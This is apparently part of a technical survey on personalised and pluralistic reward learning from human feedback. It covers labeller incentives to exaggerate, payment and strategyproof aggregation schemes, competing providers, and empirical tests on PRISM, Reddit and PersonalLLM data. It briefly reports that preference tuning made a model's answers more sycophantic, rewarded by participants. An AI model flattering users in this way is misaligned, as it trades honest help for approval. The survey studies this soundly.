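Developers often collect labels from one group of people and serve another. In that case pooled training uses the labellers' shares as weights. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, make this precise for linear rewards and a policy that chooses between two responses with the fitted Bradley-Terry probabilities. They prove that everyone's expected reward is the same as if the system picked a random labeller for each query and followed that person's choice. At the minimum of the training loss,

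$$\mathbb{E}_z\big[\big(\sigma(\hat\theta^\top z)-\mu_z\big)\,z\big]=0,$$

where $z$ is the difference in features between the two responses and $\mu_z$ is the share of labellers who choose the first. The policy affects users' rewards only through the average of $\sigma(\hat\theta^\top z)\,z$, so replacing its probabilities with the labellers' shares changes nobody's expected reward. The result requires the same mix of queries in training and in use.

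If the chatbot's labellers have the same 60/40 mix as its users, the policy gives the short answer 53.6% of the time, and thorough users get an expected reward of 1.86. If only 10% of the labellers are thorough and users' tastes stay the same, it gives the short answer 79% of the time, and thorough users get 0.82. A policy that simply maximises the fitted reward changes more abruptly, switching everyone to the long answer once thorough labellers exceed about 44% of the pool.

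If developers record types, they can remove the bias by weighting each type's fitted reward by its share of users, but this doesn't fix the shortage of data. When two types are equally common among users but supply 99% and 1% of the labels, the average error is almost four times what it would be with an even split. Offsetting that would take about 15 times as many labels. If a type supplies no labels, weighting cannot help.

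The trait-based model of Lee and colleagues offers a way to serve people who supplied no labels, such as the preschool children in their example, but predicting the children's rewards from college students' choices requires extrapolation. If the students are evenly spread between 18 and 22 and a reward changes linearly with age, the standard error of the predicted reward at age 4 is about 11 times that at age 20. The coverage coefficient accounts for this part of the error, but not for the possibility that the relationship may stop being linear somewhere between 4 and 18.

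A policy can harm some users even when the labellers it was trained on match the users perfectly. Wojtowicz and colleagues estimated the preferences of 2,387 annotators who had compared language-model responses, and calculated how each would fare under several policies. Both pooled training and maximising total welfare left some annotators worse off than a random choice between the two responses would have. The researchers propose setting a minimum level of welfare for every person. The best policy under these limits maximises a weighted sum of everyone's welfare, with extra weight for people who would otherwise fall below their minimum. In the annotators' data, a small number of people accounted for the welfare that everyone else lost under these limits.

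### Why exaggeration pays

A common policy also gives labellers a reason to misreport. Suppose developers fit a reward for each type and choose the answer with the highest average. When brief users report honestly, they pick the short answer 88% of the time, which implies a gap of 2 points, and the long answer wins. If they picked the short answer 94% of the time, the estimated gap would be 2.75, and the short answer would win, with $0.6\times2.75=1.65$ against 1.6. Each brief user would gain 2 points per prompt and each thorough user would lose 4. Developers could not detect this from the data, because a labeller who exaggerates slightly makes the same choices as one who reads more attentively.

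A labeller can also gain by pretending to dislike something. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two labellers and two features. The first labeller values only the first feature, and the second only the second. Response A has half a unit of each feature, and response B has three quarters of a unit of the first feature alone. If both labellers report honestly, A wins with a total reward of 1 against 0.75. If the first labeller pretends to dislike the second feature, B wins. The first labeller's reward then rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and the second's falls from 0.5 to 0. A similar lie works against MaxMin-RLHF.

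They also construct a case in which one strategic labeller out of $k$ destroys almost all the welfare. The stated size of the loss needs correcting, because they define welfare as an average over labellers but use the sum in this proof. By this report's calculation, if rewards lie between −1 and 1 and the estimates are accurate, one labeller who gains by lying can lower average welfare by at most $2/k$, or 0.002 with 1,000 labellers. A coordinated group making up a tenth of the labellers could lower it by up to 0.2.

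Annotators can also manipulate pooled training without labeller records. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* points out that the implicit Borda count gives them a reason to misreport. They can hurt a strong rival of their favourite response by voting against it, even when they prefer that rival to the alternative shown.

### Charging people for their influence

Park and colleagues propose a payment scheme for a setting in which labellers report a probability for each answer instead of picking one. In their example, one labeller gives the first answer 60% and all the others give it 20%. A rule based on the lowest probability that anyone gives each answer produces a collective probability of 33% for the first answer. If the first labeller reports 87% instead, the collective probability rises to the 60% that labeller wanted.

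The scheme adapts the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism from auction theory. The system picks the collective opinion $q$ with the smallest total distance from all the reports $P_j$, then charges labeller $i$ for the distance that $i$'s report adds for everyone else:

$$c_i=\sum_{j\ne i}D(P_j,q)-\min_{q'}\sum_{j\ne i}D(P_j,q').$$

The last term does not depend on labeller $i$'s report. The labeller therefore wants to minimise the distance from $q$ to their own true opinion plus the distances to everyone else's reports. The system minimises that sum if the labeller reports honestly, so honesty is the best strategy whatever the others do.

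Suppose two labellers' true figures for the first answer are 0.6 and 0.2, and $D$ is the squared difference. If both report honestly, $q=0.4$, and the first labeller loses 0.04 from distance and 0.04 from payment, or 0.08 in total. If the first labeller reported 1.0 instead, $q$ would rise to 0.6 and the distance would fall to zero, but the payment would rise to 0.16.

The proof assumes that labellers trade money against distance at a fixed rate and that an organisation has the power to charge them. Park and colleagues suggest taxes or adjustments to labellers' pay. The charges would also be uneven. With nine honest labellers at 0.2 and one at 0.6, the one at 0.6 pays 81 times as much as each of the others, because that report moves the result most. Developers who want to hear from rare types would then be charging them extra for answering. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*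 (2026) points to peer prediction, an older family of methods that pay for truthful opinions when nobody can check the answers. Some of these methods reward agreement between people, which could also put people with rare tastes at a disadvantage.

### Honest reports without payments

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, without payments, any strategyproof method, meaning one under which nobody can gain by misreporting, sometimes achieves only $1/k$ of the best possible welfare, where $k$ is the number of labellers. They use a classic theorem from voting theory, which shows that such a method has two basic options, following one fixed person or choosing between two fixed responses. For example, ten labellers might each have a different favourite worth 1, while all rating the same second choice at 0.99 and everything else at about zero. Following one person would then give an average of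 about 0.1, whereas the shared second choice would give 0.99.

To avoid this result, they assume that a policy can set the average level of each feature independently of the others. Their method estimates every labeller's weights, takes the median weight for each feature, and chooses a policy pessimistically. A labeller whose weight is already above the median cannot move it by claiming a larger one. Estimation errors leave a small incentive to lie, of order $\Lambda\sqrt{d/n}$ with $n$ comparisons per labeller. Here $\Lambda$ must measure coverage of every policy, since a lie could lead to any of them. If everyone is honest, the bound on suboptimality is of order

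$$\sqrt{\frac dk}+k\,\Lambda^\star\sqrt{\frac dn},$$

where $\Lambda^\star$ covers only the best policy. More labellers reduce the first term but increase the second. With $\Lambda^\star=1$ and all constants set to 1, the terms are equal at $n=k^3$, which means a million comparisons from each of 100 labellers.

The first term also relies on a lemma that the median approaches the average as more labellers join, which is true for symmetric distributions of tastes but not in general. Of the chatbot's users, 60% want brief answers and place a weight of −2 on length, while the other 40% place a weight of 4. The average is 0.4, which favours the long answer, but the median is −2 however many people take part. Because the method prevents exaggeration by ignoring how strongly people feel, it gives everyone the short answer and loses 0.4 points per prompt.

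Wojtowicz and colleagues study rules that treat each person's report on a query as a vote for one side. These rules are strategyproof for linear rewards. One of them, "random dictatorship", follows a randomly chosen person on each query. For the chatbot, it gives the short answer 60% of the time and an average reward of 1.36, compared with 1.6 for the long answer. In the worst case, where a few people care intensely and the majority hardly at all, the welfare lost can be any multiple of the welfare that remains. The loss was moderate in the researchers' four datasets, which also cover kidney allocation, food donations and moral dilemmas.

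A weaker guarantee may be enough in practice. The method in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) limits how much a group can gain by misreporting, and each group still does best by naming its true favourite. The analysis counts only the probability the policy gives to that favourite, so it leaves out what a group gets from its second choice.

### What personalisation settles

If the system learns each user's reward from that user's own comparisons and responds accordingly, users no longer compete over a single answer. Those who prefer brief answers have no reason to exaggerate, because the long answers given to other users don't affect them and a false report would only make their own responses worse. Part of the incentive returns when users share data, because a member of a group with one fitted reward can still pull the group's estimate towards their own taste by exaggerating.

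The case against relying on personalisation is that it guarantees only what users prefer in their comparisons. With zero regret, users get the responses they would choose, whether or not those responses are good for them. Someone who always picks the more reassuring of two medical answers will get reassurance even when they should see a doctor.

Comparisons also depend on what people believe about the system. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) finds that learning works better when labellers' beliefs about an agent's abilities are accurate, and recommends showing them the agent's behaviour before asking for preferences. A thorough user who assumes the chatbot invents its references may reject every answer that has them. From those comparisons, the system would correctly learn to leave references out, even if they were accurate and the user would have wanted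 them.

A user's reward might not include other people's interests. A perfectly personalised system can help someone write a persuasive but misleading review, and the regret would not include the harm to readers. Other decisions can't be personalised. A hospital can give a kidney to only one patient, even if people disagree about who should receive it.

### When providers compete

The bounds so far assume that the developer wants to serve users. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) instead considers providers with their own goals, such as getting doctors to prescribe a particular drug. Each provider commits to a way of conversing, and each user then picks the provider that helps them most and decides what to do.

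The main condition, Weak Market Alignment, has two parts. First, each provider's goals must split into separate components, one for each user's action. Second, each user's utility must be a weighted sum, with no negative weights, of the components that different providers attach to that user. Under this condition, no single provider has to share the user's goals.

Under this condition, personalisation ensures that each user does about as well in every Nash equilibrium as they would with a perfectly aligned provider that knows only what all the providers know. In a Nash equilibrium, no provider can gain by changing its own behaviour alone. Suppose one user did worse. Any provider could then win that user by offering them the ideal conversation and leaving everyone else's unchanged. No provider gains from doing so in equilibrium, so the component each provider attaches to this user would not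 increase. The user's utility is a weighted sum of those components, so it would not increase either, which contradicts the assumption that the ideal conversation was better.

The argument fails if providers must treat everyone alike. In an example adapted from the paper, two users each get 1 for guessing a hidden number correctly and 0.1 for not guessing. Both providers know the number. The first gets 1/3 if user A guesses correctly and 2/3 if user B does not guess, and the second gets the same payoffs with the users swapped. A provider that reveals the number to both users gets 1/3, and one that stays silent gets 2/3. It is therefore an equilibrium for both to stay silent, which leaves each user with 0.1. With personalisation, the first provider can tell only A the number and the second can tell only B, so both users get 1. Personalisation also preserves existing users' guarantees when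 someone with unusual preferences joins the market. A common policy may not, and in another example a newcomer reduces an existing user's utility from 1 to 2/3.

Collina and colleagues checked the condition on survey data, with demographic groups as users and language models as providers. They measured utility by how often a group or model gives each answer. Weighted sums of the models' answers approximated the groups' answers well, and adding models improved the fit, although some groups were harder to match. The results show that existing models differ in useful ways, but they don't test competition, because the models had no incentives tied to users' choices.

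The guarantee also weakens for users who matter little to providers. If each provider's goals split into components only up to an error $e$, user $i$'s guarantee falls by

$$2e\sum_j\frac{w_{ji}}{\lambda_{ji}},$$

where $\lambda_{ji}$ is the importance of user $i$ to provider $j$, and $w_{ji}$ is the weight of that provider's component in the user's utility. Suppose one provider matches a group's tastes exactly and values the group in proportion to its share $p$ of the market. The reduction is then $2e/p$. For a group with a 1% share, an error of 0.005 is enough to remove the whole guarantee, since utilities lie between 0 and 1.

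## Do the assumptions hold for language models?

The guarantees for personalised reward learning depend on assumptions that researchers can check against people's judgements of real text. Most checks use three datasets. For PRISM, 1,500 people in 75 countries talked to 21 language models in 2023 and rated the answers. The Reddit data record individual workers' choices between two summaries of a post. PersonalLLM, which Lee and colleagues used to test LoCo-RLHF, has only simulated users, and in the tests below each user's taste is a weighted mixture of ten existing reward models.

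### A few shared factors

In *LoRe*, Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025) applied the shared-feature model to language models almost unchanged. They froze an existing reward model and used the 4,096 numbers from its second-to-last layer as features. They then used the training users' comparisons to learn a few shared features, called base rewards, and each user's weights on them. The common model in their tests is one weighted sum of the same 4,096 features.

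New users supplied 9 comparisons each in PersonalLLM, 50 each in the Reddit data and about 3.9 each in PRISM. LoRe predicted their other choices better than the common model did in all three. Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026) later ran the same comparison in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, training all the parameters of a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B. They also tested their own method, VRF, which combines base rewards as LoRe does but estimates how uncertain each user's weights on those rewards are. The table gives the percentage of new users' choices that each model predicted correctly.

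| Data | New users | Common model, first test | LoRe, first test | Common model, retest | LoRe, retest | VRF, retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM, most diverse users | simulated | 86.4 | 93.3 | 90.5 | 88.6 | 95.1 |
| Reddit, 150 comparisons per training user | real | 64.3 | 66.7 | 60.4 | 61.0 | 62.4 |
| PRISM | real | 61.0 | 71.0 | 60.2 | 59.7 | 61.6 |

In the retest, LoRe did worse than the common model on simulated users and no better on PRISM, where the half-point gap is within the variation between runs. The original ten-point gain was surprising, given fewer than four answers per person. The two tests used different networks and training methods, so we can't tell which change removed the gain. VRF beat the common model on all three datasets, but by 4.6 points for simulated users and only 2.0 and 1.4 for real ones.

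LoRe's advantage over the common model on Reddit also shrank with more training data. It was 6.2 points with 100 comparisons from each training user and 2.4 points with 150, because the common model improved more than LoRe did.

Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, use the same kind of model but choose each new user's questions to reduce uncertainty about that user's weights. They first tested the method on 84 simulated users, each with two traits, such as a liking for concise or formal answers. With five answers from a new user, it beat a shared reward model. Fifteen questions chosen this way worked as well as more than 40 random ones.

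They had a language model play PRISM's participants and label shared pairs of responses. They couldn't use PRISM's own ratings because the participants wrote their own prompts and so did not judge the same pairs. With 40 answers per simulated participant, using more than six base rewards brought little improvement. This result comes closest to a count of the shared factors, but it counts the differences that a language model attributes to people. New users' choices may also be harder to predict than these tests suggest. In the retest by Lee, Kweon and colleagues, the method correctly predicted 94.4% of choices for simulated users it had trained on but only 81.1% for new ones, well below the common model's 90.5%.

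Shenfeld and colleagues also recruited 28 volunteers. Each made 15 comparisons, which determined their weights, and then chose 15 times between a default GPT-4o answer and a personalised version of it. The volunteers picked the personalised version 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%). This result comes from real people judging newly generated text, after very few comparisons. But the study did not include an answer optimised for a common reward, so some of the benefit may have come from changes that nearly all the volunteers liked.

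The best evidence that real people share some structure comes from users with a lot of data. *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF* tests its method on the same five busy Reddit workers that Park and colleagues studied. The method adds small trainable matrices, called adapters, to a frozen network, and all five workers share one part of them. It predicted 74.65% of held-out choices with Llama 3 8B, against 73.25% for the best earlier method, and 66.93% against 66.13% with GPT-J 6B. For most workers it also beat both a single common adapter and five separate ones. The best versions began by training on everybody's comparisons together. The study did not test new users.

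That paper's bound on the average loss contains the fourth root of the squared variation per user that the shared structure misses. If this squared variation is 0.01, its fourth root is about 0.32, and collecting more comparisons does not reduce it. A small misfit can therefore dominate the bound.

A coarser version of the idea is to divide people into groups. Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026), in *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, split 21 real Reddit workers into two groups and trained a reward model for each. The group models predicted 53.2% and 52.7% of held-out choices, while a single model for all the workers predicted 52.1%. All three are close to guessing, and the study gives no margins of error. The groups are also doubtful. The researchers formed them by comparing a learned 16-number vector for each worker, and the highest similarity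 they list is 0.45. By this author's calculation, about seven of the 210 pairs would be at least that similar if the vectors were random.

### When the model writes new text

Predicting a choice between two existing answers is easier than writing an answer that a particular person will prefer. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, tested the harder task on the people who had supplied the data. They invited 530 PRISM participants back after two years to talk to four models without knowing which was which:

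- the original Llama 3.1 8B;
- the same model tuned on all participants' ratings together;
- a version tuned on those ratings that also learned an individual setting for each participant;
- a model that received a description of the participant in its prompt.

The individually tuned model's settings for each person are weighted combinations of shared components, so it builds the shared-factor assumption into the policy itself. Participants chose its first answer 31.8% of the time, compared with 28.5% for the pooled model, 22.0% for the original and 17.7% for the prompted one. After whole conversations, they rated the individually tuned model 5.8 points out of 100 above the original and the pooled model 4.3 points above it, so about three quarters of the gain required no personalisation. The remaining 1.5-point difference in ratings was statistically significant, but the two tuned models did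 not differ significantly in how often people ranked them first.

The difference may be small partly because prompts already contain information about who is asking. Kirk and colleagues note that people with different preferences tend to ask about different things, so a pooled model can adapt to users indirectly. In the terms of the first section, this would shrink the gap between the best common policy and the best personalised one.

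Answer length also complicates the comparison. Both tuned models wrote longer answers than the original, and each extra 100 characters in a first answer multiplied its odds of being chosen by 1.57. Controlling for length reduced both models' advantages over the original. The pooled model's advantage shrank more, and the individually tuned model's remained significant. Tuning also made answers more sycophantic, by half a point on a ten-point scale. Participants rewarded sycophancy, so it would count as an improvement under a regret bound.

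The same study had GPT-4o play each participant, using their profile, and rank the four models. Its rankings were very close to the human ones on average but poor for individuals. It identified a participant's favourite model 40% of the time when it read their actual conversations and 32% when it held its own, compared with 25% by chance. Participants' own ratings and rankings agreed on the favourite 69% of the time. Simulated users can therefore help to compare methods on average, but tests of personalisation depend on the individual judgements that they get wrong.

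A general-purpose language model doesn't seem able to judge on a person's behalf from a description of that person alone. In *Test-Time Personalization* (2026), a language model with a description of the user picked the best of 30 generated texts. Its choices between pairs were no better than chance, and the texts it selected overlapped with the reference text only 1.3% more than random picks did. A reward model trained for each user raised the overlap by 15.5%. Overlap measures similarity in wording, and nobody asked the users which text they preferred.

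A reward model trained on human ratings can still judge personalised answers poorly. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), reward models' scores had a correlation of only about 0.3 with human ratings of such answers. The annotators agreed only moderately with one another, so part of the problem is that an average rating is a poor target for learning how well an answer suits one person.

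### Features that change during training

The linear theorems assume the features are fixed in advance. LoRe meets this condition because its network is frozen, but most reward training changes the network's features, so the coverage coefficient at the start of training no longer describes the final reward function. The retest of LoRe is weak evidence that this matters. With trainable features, the common model did better than LoRe on simulated users, although the change of network may explain part of the difference.

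*A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF* tries to cover this case by replacing linearity with the weaker condition that rewards change smoothly with the network's weights. Its proof appears to have a gap. It uses the mean value theorem to conclude that two sets of weights must be close if they predict similar choice probabilities, but smoothness implies only the converse, that close weights predict similar probabilities. In a neural network, very different weights can produce identical rewards, so the proof needs a further assumption that rules this out.

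Even with fixed features, training changes the responses. PRISM asked the models to stay under 50 words, to limit the influence of length on ratings. In the follow-up, the tuned models' first answers averaged 355 characters (roughly 60 words), compared with 306 for the original. People's ratings had pushed the policy towards answers slightly longer than most of those they had rated, and the data give less information about the reward for answers of that length.

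### Choices and the Bradley-Terry model

The theory recovers reward differences from choice probabilities, so those probabilities have to be accurate. Lee, Kweon and colleagues scored the common model by the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the option each person chose. Lower is better, and always assigning 50% scores 0.693. The common model scored 0.686 on PRISM and 0.258 for simulated users. On Reddit, with 100 comparisons per training user, it scored 0.757, worse than always assigning 50%, even though it picked the right summary in 59.5% of cases.

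VRF improved these scores to 0.635 on PRISM and 0.686 on Reddit. But with 150 Reddit comparisons per training user, it scored 0.720, again worse than always predicting 50%. The models are overconfident, so the reward differences they imply are too large. This would distort any objective that weighs one user type's gain against another's loss. Overconfidence doesn't prove the Bradley-Terry model is wrong, though, since a correct model fitted to too little data would also be overconfident.

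*MixDPO* (Imai, Heydari and colleagues, 2026) examines a more specific assumption, that reward differences affect every choice equally strongly. It modifies DPO so that the strength of this effect varies randomly between comparisons, and it learns the distribution of strengths. With the small model Pythia-2.8B, this raised the win rate by 11.2 points, as judged by GPT-4-Turbo rather than people. On held-out human choices in PRISM, it also increased the gap in log-probability between chosen and rejected answers, averaged with equal weight on each demographic group. Part of that increase could be a change of scale, because a policy that assumes weaker effects needs larger gaps to explain the same choices.

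These results could come from a population in which each person follows Bradley-Terry but some choose more consistently than others, or from people whose individual choices violate the model. Telling these apart would require many repeated choices by one person among the same few responses, which PRISM does not contain.

### Preferences that stay the same

Between 2023 and 2025, the share of the 530 returning participants who used language models every day rose from 5% to 32%. Their stated preferences changed much less. When Kirk and colleagues showed them what they had written in 2023 about how an AI system should behave, 92% agreed that it still described their preferences. Just under half edited it, mostly in small ways. The only preference that became significantly more common was for personalised guidance, which rose from 42% to 50%.

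The theorems assume that a person's choices between particular answers are stable, but those choices can change even while a general statement such as "be concise and honest" remains true of the person. The experiment offers indirect evidence on stability, because individual settings based on two-year-old ratings still helped slightly. This could be because individual tastes were weak but lasting, or because they were stronger but had partly changed.

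How researchers measure preferences also affects the result. When participants rated and ranked the same four conversations in one sitting, their ratings and rankings had different favourites in 31% of cases. Agreement between participants' stated preferences and their behaviour, such as which model they wrote to first, was only 30% to 39%. A system that learns from behaviour may therefore converge on a different reward function from one that learns from explicit comparisons, even if both functions are stable.

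### Enough comparisons per person

PRISM has 68,371 ratings, or about 46 per person. Participants rated up to four answers to their opening question and two at each later turn. Pairing all the answers to the same question gives at most about 45 comparisons per person, by the author's count, and many of them reuse the same ratings. Studies usually keep far fewer. *PEARL* (2026) uses only exchanges with four answers whose ratings differ by more than 30 points out of 100, which leaves 5,011 of 27,151 exchanges, or about three per person. The Reddit data have far more comparisons per worker, about 3,750 according to *One Adapts to Any* (2026), but come from only 40 workers.

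The next table puts such numbers into the one-type bound with 4,096 features. As in the earlier worked example, confidence is 95%, the universal constant is 1, and rewards lie between −1 and 1, so the largest possible loss is 2. The coverage coefficient is also set to 1, which is generous.

| Comparisons from one person | $\sqrt{d/n}$ | Bound on the loss, 4,096 features | Bound on the loss, six known features |
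|---|---|---|---|
| 3.9 (LoRe's new users in PRISM) | 32.5 | 310 | 14.5 |
| 45 (most that PRISM allows) | 9.5 | 91 | 4.3 |
| 3,750 (average Reddit worker) | 1.05 | 10 | 0.47 |
| 5,373 (each of the five busiest workers) | 0.87 | 8.3 | 0.39 |

With 4,096 features, the bound exceeds the largest possible loss in every row, so it rules out no outcome. One person would have to make about 93,000 comparisons before it ruled any out. The real situation is worse, because the coverage coefficient can be infinite with fewer than 4,096 comparisons.

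Sharing features doesn't make the guarantee useful at PRISM's scale. LoRe trained on 643 people with an average of 3.8 comparisons each. With six shared features, Zhong and colleagues' bound on a user's reward error is about 22 before the slope factor, compared with 33 when each user's reward is learned separately. With unlimited users it would still be about 3. Their theorem also requires well over 4,096 comparisons from each user, so it doesn't apply here. If the six features were known exactly, the bound for a new user would fall below 2 after about 200 comparisons. Reddit workers supply that many, but PRISM participants don't.

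Yet the volunteers in the GPT-4o study preferred their personalised answers after only 15 comparisons, where the bound with six known features is 7.4. The bound allows for the worst reward function and the least informative data. A pre-trained network probably makes the task much easier, because it already separates most good answers from bad ones and its 4,096 features tend to vary together. The number of directions that matter may be far smaller than 4,096, but someone would have to measure it before it could be used in the theorem.

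The bound is more useful for comparing two designs, because the unknown constants cancel if they are the same in both. Collecting four times as many comparisons from a user halves the bound. Estimating six unknown weights instead of 4,096 divides it by about 21, which explains why methods for new users fit so few parameters.

Actual losses may not follow these proportions. For the simulated users of Shenfeld and colleagues, personalised answers beat the original model's 77%, 83% and 85% of the time after 5, 10 and 20 answers from the user. If the shortfall fell in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, the 6-point rise between 5 and 10 answers would be followed by a rise of about 4 points between 10 and 20. The actual rise was 2 points, but each win rate is uncertain by nearly 2 points, so the data are too imprecise to establish the rate. The size of the loss is even harder to derive from theory, because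 it depends on constants that the theorems leave unspecified or set for the worst case. Developers have to measure it for each type of user, on choices that the system has not seen.
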